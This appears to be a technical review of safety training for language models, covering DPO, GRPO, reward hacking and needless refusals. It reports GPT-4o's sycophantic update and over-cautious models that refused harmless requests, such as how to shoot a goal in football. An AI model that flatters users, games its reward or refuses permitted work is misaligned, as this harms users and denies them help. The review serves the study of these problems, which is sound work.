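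The researchers selected 30,000 (11.6%) of the 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. The table shows the share of attack prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, averaged across four benchmarks.

| Model | Before DPO | 30,000 random pairs | 30,000 chosen pairs | All 259,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.6% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.6% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 97.7% |

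Training on the chosen pairs cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 3.5%, while training on random pairs cut it to 7%. Only a small set of added weights was trained, and selecting the pairs took less than 24 minutes.

These results depended on variety among the selected pairs. When Zhang and colleagues selected pairs by strength alone, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. The method should tend to leave out pairs of near-identical refusals, because their small difference vectors would give them low strength. However, the paper didn't measure displacement, and the paired answers in its datasets usually already differed sharply.

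Together, the studies support using pairs whose answers clearly differ in safety but come from the same model and have a similar style. The team with several thousand harmful requests could sample several answers to each, keep the requests that produce both a refusal and a harmful answer, and then choose a varied set. If the model refuses a request every time, the team could use that request for testing instead of DPO training.

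### Checks to run during training

Before training, the team should count the pairs that contain two refusals or two harmful answers, and compute length-normalized CHES for every pair. Reading the highest-scoring pairs will show whether their answers differ in substance. The scores depend on the model, so the team has to recompute them in each round of iterative DPO.

During training, the team can track the log-probability of a fixed sample of preferred refusals. Recording the first ten or so tokens separately helps because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* links displacement to a small number of outlier tokens, so a large fall in the total log-probability may come from only a few tokens.

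This log-probability can mislead on its own, so the team also needs to sample answers to held-out harmful requests and measure how often the model refuses:

| Log-probability of preferred refusals | Refusal rate on held-out requests | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady or rising | Other refusals are gaining probability | Continue, and read a sample of answers |
| Falling | Falling | Harmful answers are gaining probability | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and remove similar pairs |
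| Rising | Falling | The model is learning the stored refusals but not refusing new requests | Add more varied requests |
| Rising | Rising | Training is working, or the model is refusing too much | Check legitimate requests |

A small test is enough to catch a drop in refusals as large as Llama's. With 100 held-out requests and a refusal rate near 75%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 41-point drop would be obvious. Reliably detecting a drop from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 independent answers at each checkpoint. The team could run the small test often and the large one only on checkpoints it might release.

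## How reinforcement learning can leave harmful answers in place

Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model samples, so it can correct harmful answers that are missing from DPO's stored pairs. This works only if harmful answers receive a lower reward than safe ones. The model must also give a safe answer at least occasionally, because training can directly reinforce only sampled answers. If either condition fails, harmful answers can persist through a long training run.

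### When the reward misses the harm

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward without improving the answers, because the model has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues showing that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

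*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the problem to the language model's answers becoming less and less like the SFT model's answers, which the reward model learned from. Standard RLHF may not produce the best model even with unlimited training data. DPO has a similar weakness. According to the survey, methods like it can over-optimize before they finish a single pass over their data.

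In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, published a week later, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because it could affect users' mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

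The weight given to user ratings can determine which answer reinforcement learning favors. Suppose a user plans to quit a job in anger. An answer that questions the plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while an answer that encourages it scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the questioning answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the encouraging answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60.

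Reward models can also fail on plainly harmful requests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a model would probably reward needless refusals, and it might also reward answers that apologise and then give harmful instructions.

Small errors matter more when a system searches through more answers for a high-scoring one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling with a safety filter that removes some answers before the reward model picks one. If 2% of sampled answers are harmful but pass the filter, and the reward model always ranks these highest, the system picks a harmful answer 2% of the time with one sample, 28% with 16 and 87% with 100. PPO and GRPO also search through many samples and reinforce the highest-scoring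 ones, so they face a similar risk.

A second automated judge may not catch the problem. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges used as rewards, found that the judges shared a blind spot, which is a reason to have people audit some answers. Developers can also train the reward model on both harmful answers and needless refusals. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers paired safe answers with harmful ones on harmful prompts, and with needless refusals on safe prompts.

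### When every sampled answer is harmful

If every answer in a GRPO group is equally harmful, the advantages are all zero, so even a perfect reward provides no training signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, examines how often this happens and what the model learns instead.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a particular harmful request safely, and $G$ the number of answers in a group. If the samples are independent, all of them are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are harmful with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group contains both kinds is therefore

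$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of a safe answer, $p$ | Mixed groups with $G=8$ | Mixed groups with $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

With GRPO, the model therefore learns least from the requests it most consistently answers harmfully. Larger groups help, but they require more compute and still rarely include a safe answer when $p$, the probability of sampling one, is tiny.

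With pass-or-fail grading and a group of eight answers, a single safe answer is enough to give a strong signal. It has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the seven harmful answers has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight answers are safe or all eight are harmful, every advantage is zero, so the advantages don't distinguish a request that the model always handles well from one that it always mishandles.

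Researchers call this loss of signal "advantage collapse". In Chen and colleagues' preliminary runs with pass-or-fail safety rewards, half of the groups of eight contained only harmful answers. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable when the updates no longer have any effect.

PPO's value model offers only partial protection. If it predicts a higher reward than the harmful answers receive, those answers have negative advantages and training makes them less likely. But that update does not specifically raise the probability of a refusal. Once the value model learns to predict a low reward for the request, the advantages shrink towards zero.

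Graded rewards can restore a training signal, but that signal may favour answers that are still harmful. If four answers score 0.1 for safety and four score 0.2, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, because it divides by the standard deviation. Four completely harmful and four completely safe answers would get the same advantages. Reinforcing the less harmful answers may lead to safe ones in small steps, as seems to have happened with Xu and colleagues' PPO model, but training can also stall while the answers are still harmful.

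### How an entropy bonus can spread harmful answers

Some developers add an entropy bonus to GRPO, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers. The aim is to keep the model exploring. When all the advantages are zero, the objective reduces to the KL penalty and this bonus:

$$-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda_H\,H(\pi)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and the two $\lambda$ coefficients set the strength of each term. Chen and colleagues consider a request for which every answer within the model's reach is harmful and earns the same reward. Maximizing the objective over those answers, with probabilities that sum to one, gives

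$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, common answers become less common and rare ones more common. The researchers set both coefficients to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. If the model has three ways of explaining how to break into an email account, with probabilities of 81%, 16% and 3%, the new probabilities are 61%, 27% and 12%. The answers are more varied, but all of them are still harmful.

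The theorem assumes that the model has no realistic chance of producing a safe answer. If a refusal has even a small probability, an entropy bonus can raise that probability too, and GRPO can reinforce the refusal once it appears in a group of sampled answers. The bonus could therefore help the model find safe answers, or it could only make the harmful ones more varied.

In the experiments, the rate of harmful answers to difficult requests stayed high during GRPO, while the harmful answers became more varied in meaning (their semantic entropy rose). Chen and colleagues call this "unsafe diversification". It would count as an improvement on a diversity score that included harmful requests.

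### Where plain GRPO made things worse

The next table shows results for four reasoning models before and after plain GRPO. The first three columns give harmful-answer rates, and the last gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 8.31% → 31.95% | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
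| Qwen3 8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 4.5% → 2.2% | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 63.6% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 54.0% → 7.7% | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.40% → 25.60% |

GRPO lowered harm in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the Qwen models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the HarmBench requests. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3 4B's harmful answers rose from 26 to 100 out of 313, an increase that did not occur with Qwen3 8B. Advantage collapse explains why harm might persist but not why it would rise this much, since a group with no signal should leave the model roughly unchanged. The increase may come from reinforcing the less harmful answers in all-harmful groups, or from side effects of training on other prompts.

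DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B had the opposite problem: its harmful-answer rates fell steeply, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 1 to 64 out of 250. Evidently, the model did sample refusals during training, and the training reinforced them too broadly.

DPO did no better than GRPO on Qwen3 8B, the only model on which Chen and colleagues report both methods. Its harmful-answer rates were 31.9% on HarmBench, 2.9% on StrongREJECT and 34.9% on WildJailbreak, each slightly higher than GRPO's. Both methods had a 2% rate of needless refusals.

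General remedies for advantage collapse did not help either. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several, including DAPO, which samples again when a group's rewards are identical, and RL-ZVP, which builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Chen and colleagues tested three others. Average safety error, the mean of the three harmful-answer rates and the needless-refusal rate, was 15.5% with plain GRPO and 16.1% to 16.5% with these three. A remedy can restore a training signal without making safe answers more likely to appear in the samples. Running SFT before GRPO lowered the average to 12.5%.

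### ThinkSafe: getting safe answers from the model itself

A model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to create training data in four steps.

1. They add an instruction to each harmful prompt stating that it is harmful and that the model should refuse.
2. The model writes its reasoning and answer with this instruction in place. It answers legitimate prompts without the instruction.
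3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes any answers it considers unsafe.
4. They run SFT on the remaining answers, using the original prompts without the instruction.

The instruction makes safe answers common enough to collect. For Qwen3 8B, the classifier rejected only 0.16% of the answers to harmful prompts. SFT then makes safe answers likely even without the instruction. On HarmBench, the harmful-answer rate fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, and needless refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

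Lee and colleagues also tried sampling without the instruction. They drew five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After this training, Qwen3 8B had an average safety error of 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training and far worse than ThinkSafe's 4.5%. If each answer is safe with probability $p$, this rule keeps a prompt with probability $p^5$, which is 59% when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.001% when $p$ is 0.1. It therefore discards almost all of the prompts that the model usually answers unsafely, which are the ones it needs to learn from. Keeping a prompt if any of the five answers was safe would have retained 41% of prompts with $p$ at 0.1, so the test probably overstates how much the instruction is needed.

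ThinkSafe also beat GRPO on Qwen3 0.6B. Its average safety error was 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO, and it took about 3 hours instead of 21. GRPO's reasoning accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.7% compared with 44.0%. This GRPO run used a graded safety reward, no entropy bonus and a much weaker KL penalty than Chen and colleagues used (0.04 instead of 1), so GRPO's weakness doesn't depend on their unusual settings.

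The method depends on a model's existing ability to refuse for good reasons, so Lee and colleagues warn that it may fail on base models with no safety training. It also worked less well on the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version still gave harmful answers to 74% of StrongREJECT's requests, down from 82%.

### Beacon: adding safe answers to GRPO

Chen and colleagues developed a method called Beacon, which keeps GRPO but gives it ThinkSafe's answers as examples. For each harmful prompt, they add an SFT term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer $y^*$ with $T$ tokens:

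$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{harmful}}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

If all eight sampled answers are harmful, the GRPO advantages are still zero, but the second term pushes the model towards the safe answer. As safe answers become more common, more groups contain both safe and harmful answers, so GRPO can reinforce the safe ones. Beacon also pairs the highest-scoring answer in each group with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then trains on the 75% of pairs with the largest score gaps.

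Two further changes limit needless refusals. The first is to use different rewards for harmful and legitimate prompts. A reward model scores every answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone, while on legitimate prompts it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty gets a reward of 0.6, while a helpful answer with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.93. A reward for safety alone would give both answers 1.0. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats the two kinds of prompt differently, rewarding early recognition of harmful intent on harmful prompts and penalizing refusals on benign ones.

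The other change is an extra KL penalty on legitimate prompts only. It keeps the model close to its original behaviour where that behaviour was good, without making its responses to harmful prompts any harder to change.

The table gives the average harmful-answer rate over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, followed by the needless-refusal rate.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
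|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.8% / 0.8% | 33.0% / 0.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0% / 0.4% | 20.0% / 2.0% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.9% / 1.2% | 30.8% / 6.4% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 21.5% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.0% / 0.4% | 13.0% / 25.6% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 8.2% / 0.4% |

Beacon has the lowest average harm on every model. On the Qwen models, ThinkSafe's SFT already gave most of the improvement, and GRPO with the other changes added a few points. On the DeepSeek models, GRPO reduced harm more than ThinkSafe did but caused more needless refusals, and Beacon improved on both. On HarmBench, however, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B gave harmful answers to 20.9% of requests after Beacon and 18.8% after plain GRPO. The ranking on Qwen3 8B doesn't depend on the judge. Beacon's average safety error was 1.9% when judged by either Llama Guard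 3 or human raters, and 2.1% when judged by GPT-6.

Beacon's separate rewards and extra KL penalty both reduced needless refusals in tests on Qwen3 8B. With the full method, the model refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. It refused 7.8% without the separate rewards, 6.6% without the extra KL penalty, and 14.4% with only the filtering and the safe references.

The evidence on the safe references is less clear. Adding them to the filtering raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%, but adding the separate rewards and KL penalty instead raised it to 50.4%. The reported average errors don't resolve this, because some are impossible under the paper's main definition. For example, a needless-refusal rate of 14.4% would alone make the four-part average at least 3.6%, but the reported average is 2.36%.

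### TARS: light SFT before reinforcement learning

SFT before reinforcement learning can supply safe answers, but too much of it may leave little variety in the answers GRPO learns from. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested this with a recipe called TARS, applied to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They first ran light SFT on about 3,600 reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using a moderation tool to score answers to harmful prompts and a general reward model to score answers to harmless ones.

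Early runs used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon levelled off, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions. When a user asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions could be risky and declined to give any. Mixing in harmless prompts with their own reward prevented this.

Kim and colleagues also used DPO, with an added SFT term, to train a model from the same SFT model on the same prompts. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and measured resistance to four kinds of attack and compliance with XSTest's safe prompts. TARS gave the best balance between resistance and compliance. A larger share of harmful prompts made the TARS model safer and more likely to refuse, but had little effect on the DPO model's safety.

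The researchers compared three learning rates to test how much SFT to do. They sampled eight answers to each harmless training prompt, scored them with the reward model, and used the best score as their measure of diversity.

| SFT setting | Average score of 8 answers | Best score of 8 answers | Balance of safety and refusal after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light (learning rate 0.00001) | 0.893 | 0.947 | Worst |
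| Light (0.00003, used in TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | Best |
| Heavy (0.0001, twice as many passes) | 0.849 | 0.912 | Between the two |

Light SFT gave the highest best score and the best balance after GRPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that more varied answers gave GRPO more to explore, which fits the mathematics of mixed groups. But a high best score can also come from answers that are better on average. The gap between the best and average scores is closer to a measure of variety, and it was smallest for light SFT (0.038) and largest for heavy SFT (0.064). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that moderate SFT helps than that diversity is the reason.

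For safety training, the most useful variety is a mix of safe and harmful answers to the same request. The team with several thousand harmful requests could measure this by sampling answers to each one before GRPO. If all 16 sampled answers are harmful, $p$, the chance of a safe answer, could still be as high as about 17%, and three-quarters of groups of eight would then be mixed. If all 100 out of 100 are harmful, that would put $p$ below about 3%, and the team could use ThinkSafe's instruction to produce a safe example for that request. During training, the team should count all-harmful groups separately from all-safe ones, since both produce advantages of zero.

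## Reducing harm without refusing legitimate requests

A model can give fewer harmful answers simply by refusing more requests of every kind. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning reliably avoids this. In one study DPO caused more needless refusals than PPO, and in another PPO caused three to seven times as many as DPO. How the training data and objective treat legitimate requests seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

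### Studies that disagree about which method is over-cautious

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Command, Cultivate*, trained Llama 3 8B to reason about a request before answering it. They first ran SFT on reasoning and answers that GPT-4o wrote when given a set of safety rules. They then trained the resulting model further with either DPO or PPO. They tested on 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all of which place the request inside a long scenario, such as a play or a historical archive.

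| Training | Avoided a harmful answer | Avoided a needless refusal | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.767 | 0.790 | 49 | 44 |
| SFT with reasoning | 0.905 | 0.905 | 20 | 20 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.952 | 0.866 | 10 | 28 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.924 | 0.910 | 16 | 19 |

DPO halved the harmful answers but added eight needless refusals, even though the researchers had balanced its preference pairs between harmful and harmless prompts. PPO removed only four harmful answers and left needless refusals almost unchanged. Each gap between DPO and PPO is less than 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. PPO also used more preference data, with about 3,800 pairs for its reward model compared with 738 for DPO.

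SFT with reasoning cut both harmful answers and needless refusals by more than half, far more than either method did. SFT on answers without reasoning barely changed the rate of harmful answers and made needless refusals slightly more common.

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* that PPO was more over-cautious than DPO. They trained helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful models from the same SFT model. They subtracted the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful model's to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness, used the other two models to get one for harmlessness, and added both vectors to the SFT model. They built one version of the resulting model with DPO and one with PPO, then counted how often each refused harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA.

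| Model | Refusals, DPO version | Refusals, PPO version | Harmlessness, DPO | Harmlessness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.4% | 70.7% | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 69.8% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 82.5% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The PPO versions were more harmless but refused most ordinary questions. Plain PPO might not behave this way, because each vector adds the difference between two models trained in opposite directions. The PPO harmlessness vectors were also unstable across random seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.999 for DPO.

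The gap is smaller between two of the simpler methods that Liang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B. Safe RLHF, a PPO method with a separate score for harm, refused 21% of the factual questions, while DPO on pairs labelled with safety first refused 7%. But the DPO model was less safe, scoring 6.5 for harmlessness with GPT-4o as the judge, against 8.4 for Safe RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO refuses less at the same level of safety.

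The study also gives a reason not to rely on a reward model's helpfulness score. The PPO version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 71% of the factual questions but scored higher for helpfulness than the DPO version (1.89 versus 1.39). The scoring model came from the same dataset as the training labels.

### DPO in Hausa and Arabic

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of them. Every version of the model refused all 500 harmful test prompts. The versions differed in their responses to 200 benign prompts and in the quality of their language.

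| Training | Needless refusals | Helpfulness on benign prompts | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO removed most of the needless refusals that SFT had introduced, but the judge rated 94% to 95% of the DPO models' refusals as low-quality Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to DPO rewarding a difference between two answers, not fluent writing. DPO may also have undone much of what SFT had taught, since on all three measures the DPO models are close to the untrained model, whose apparent safety came largely from its weak Hausa.

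The models also weren't useful, even with a needless-refusal rate of 11%. The paper sorts answers into helpful, partly helpful and refused, and gives half credit for partial help. A model that refuses 11% of benign prompts should therefore score at least 0.445 for helpfulness, because the other 89% would each earn at least half credit. The reported scores are near 0.25, so many answers must have been useless without counting as refusals. The study didn't test PPO, so it shows what DPO changed after SFT but not whether PPO would have done better.

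In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested DPO on a much larger set of 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts. Half of their 20,000 preference pairs used benign prompts. In the version below, each benign pair ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, which should directly discourage needless refusals.

| Model | Benign prompts refused, SFT → DPO | Harmful prompts refused, SFT → DPO |
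|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

DPO lowered the refusal rates on both harmful and legitimate prompts for three models and raised both for Llama, so no model improved on both. ALLaM's refusal rate fell four points on harmful prompts but barely fell on legitimate ones.

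A drop in the refusal rate on harmful prompts overstates the loss of safety, because some answers that do not refuse are harmless. Human annotators examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. They judged 25 to be harmful and 9 to be mixed or leaky refusals. The other 10 were confused answers or safe redirections.

Zbib and colleagues also tried benign pairs that compared two helpful answers. One Llama run with these pairs refused 29.5% of benign prompts and another refused 74.8%. The researchers ordered the training file differently for the two runs, but the software reshuffled the data, so order may not have caused the difference. A team should therefore repeat a DPO run before trusting its needless-refusal rate.

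SFT needs examples of legitimate requests just as much. With SFT on refusals alone, three of the five models refused over 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30.

### What a near-perfect safety score can cost

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, raised the safety score of Falcon 11B from 57.64% to 99.90% with the best variants of DPO. They trained the model on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, always preferring the safer answer, and tested it on about 45,000 harmful prompts, many of them reworded as attacks. Plain DPO raised the score on the ordinary prompts from 64.42% to 99.30% and cut the success rate of attacks from 45.6% to 1.0%.

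The researchers did not test needless refusals, so the result can't show whether Falcon still answered legitimate questions that sounded risky.

Alami and colleagues also measured general abilities and reported a loss in mathematics. With plain DPO, Falcon's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 0.012 to 0.004, but the model had solved only about 1% of the problems before. The loss in instruction following was clearer. That score fell from 0.387 to 0.274 with the variant that did best on ordinary harmful prompts, but only to 0.373 with plain DPO. Noise contrastive alignment, the variant they recommend, preserved the mathematics score, but 3.5% of attacks still succeeded.

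*Equilibrate RLHF*, by Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence of capability loss, because its models could do mathematics to begin with. The team ran DPO with 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples, mixed with about 260,000 general ones. The safety column below is based on 10,000 difficult requests from the company's search app. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model and safety examples | Safe answers | Average of 12 ability tests | GSM8K |
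|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 53.8% | 67.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, 20,000 | 70.9% | 67.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, 60,000 | 77.6% | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, before DPO | 54.5% | 79.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, 20,000 | 69.9% | 79.3% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, 60,000 | 76.6% | 71.0% | 78.7% |

The first 20,000 safety examples made both models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. The next 40,000 raised safety by about 7 points but lowered general ability by 7 to 8 points. Some of that loss may come from needless refusals, since declining to answer a test question counts as getting it wrong.

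Tan and colleagues did better with only 14,000 safety examples, reaching 90% safe answers on both models with no loss in average ability. They chose 10,000 prompts with openly harmful content but no malicious intent, 3,000 with malicious intent but no openly harmful content, and 1,000 with both. They also changed the DPO loss to focus on the parts of an answer that matter for safety, so the improvement isn't due to the choice of data alone.

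### Mixing helpfulness and safety pairs

The simplest way to train for both goals is to put both kinds of pair into one dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{helpful}})+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $w$ is the share of safety pairs. An RLHF team can mix the same pairs when it trains its reward model. The method needs only one preference label per pair, but it sets no limit on harm and does not guarantee safety.

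The two sets of labels can contradict each other. For the email request, a helpfulness label might favour full instructions over a refusal, and a safety label the reverse. If a share $w$ of the labels favours the refusal, the loss on that pair is lowest when the refusal's implicit reward leads by $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. The odds of a refusal over the instructions then change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

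With β at 0.1, an even split leaves the odds unchanged, a 55% share multiplies them by 7.4, and a 60% share multiplies them by 58. Real training is less extreme because it stops before the optimum and the model shares its weights across all prompts. But the calculation suggests why a small change in the mixture can make a permissive model refuse too much.

Labelling by a fixed rule, such as Xu and colleagues' safety-first rule, removes the contradiction. Other methods keep separate labels for the two goals and combine them during training:

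| Method | Labels | Separate models | Fresh answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Which answer is more helpful, which is more harmful, and whether each is safe | Reward model and cost model | Yes |
| Constrained DPO | The same, unless both scoring models already exist | Reward model and cost model | New preference labels each time the weight on harm changes |
| SafeDPO | Which answer is more helpful, and whether each is safe | None | No |

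### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains an ordinary reward model $r$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $c$ on the harm labels. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets it out, the cost model's loss has two parts. With $y_1$ as the more harmful answer and $y_2$ as the less harmful one,

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_1c(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2c(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

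where $s_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first part ranks the two answers, as a reward model does. The second pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Ordinary reward scores have no meaningful zero, so a limit on harm needs this second part.

Training then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

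PPO can't enforce such a limit directly. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method folds the limit into the reward with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, so PPO maximizes $r-\lambda(c-d)$, along with the usual KL penalty. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update as

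$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the amount by which a moving average of the cost exceeds its limit. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is 2, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to $0.1\times1\times2=0.2$, so $\lambda$ becomes $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. The table shows the effect on three answers to the email request.

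| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Combined score, λ = 1 | Combined score, λ = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3.2 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Advice on recovering your own account | 2 | −1 | 3.00 | 3.22 |

After one update, the refusal scores higher than the instructions. The recovery advice scores highest both before and after the update, so PPO will favour it if the model samples it. If the average cost then falls to −1, the next update lowers $\lambda$ to about 1.08.

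A very large $\lambda$ can still produce needless refusals. Suppose the cost model rates the recovery advice as slightly riskier than a refusal, at −0.7 instead of −1. With $\lambda$ at 1, the advice still scores higher, 2.7 to 1. With $\lambda$ at 9, the refusal scores higher, 9 to 8.3, although both answers are safe. Liang and colleagues suspect that a similar process, in which training pushes harmlessness too far, caused the refusals they saw from Safe RLHF.

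*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the training loss by $1+\lambda$. This keeps the updates from growing as $\lambda$ grows without changing which answer scores higher, but it shrinks the influence of helpfulness.

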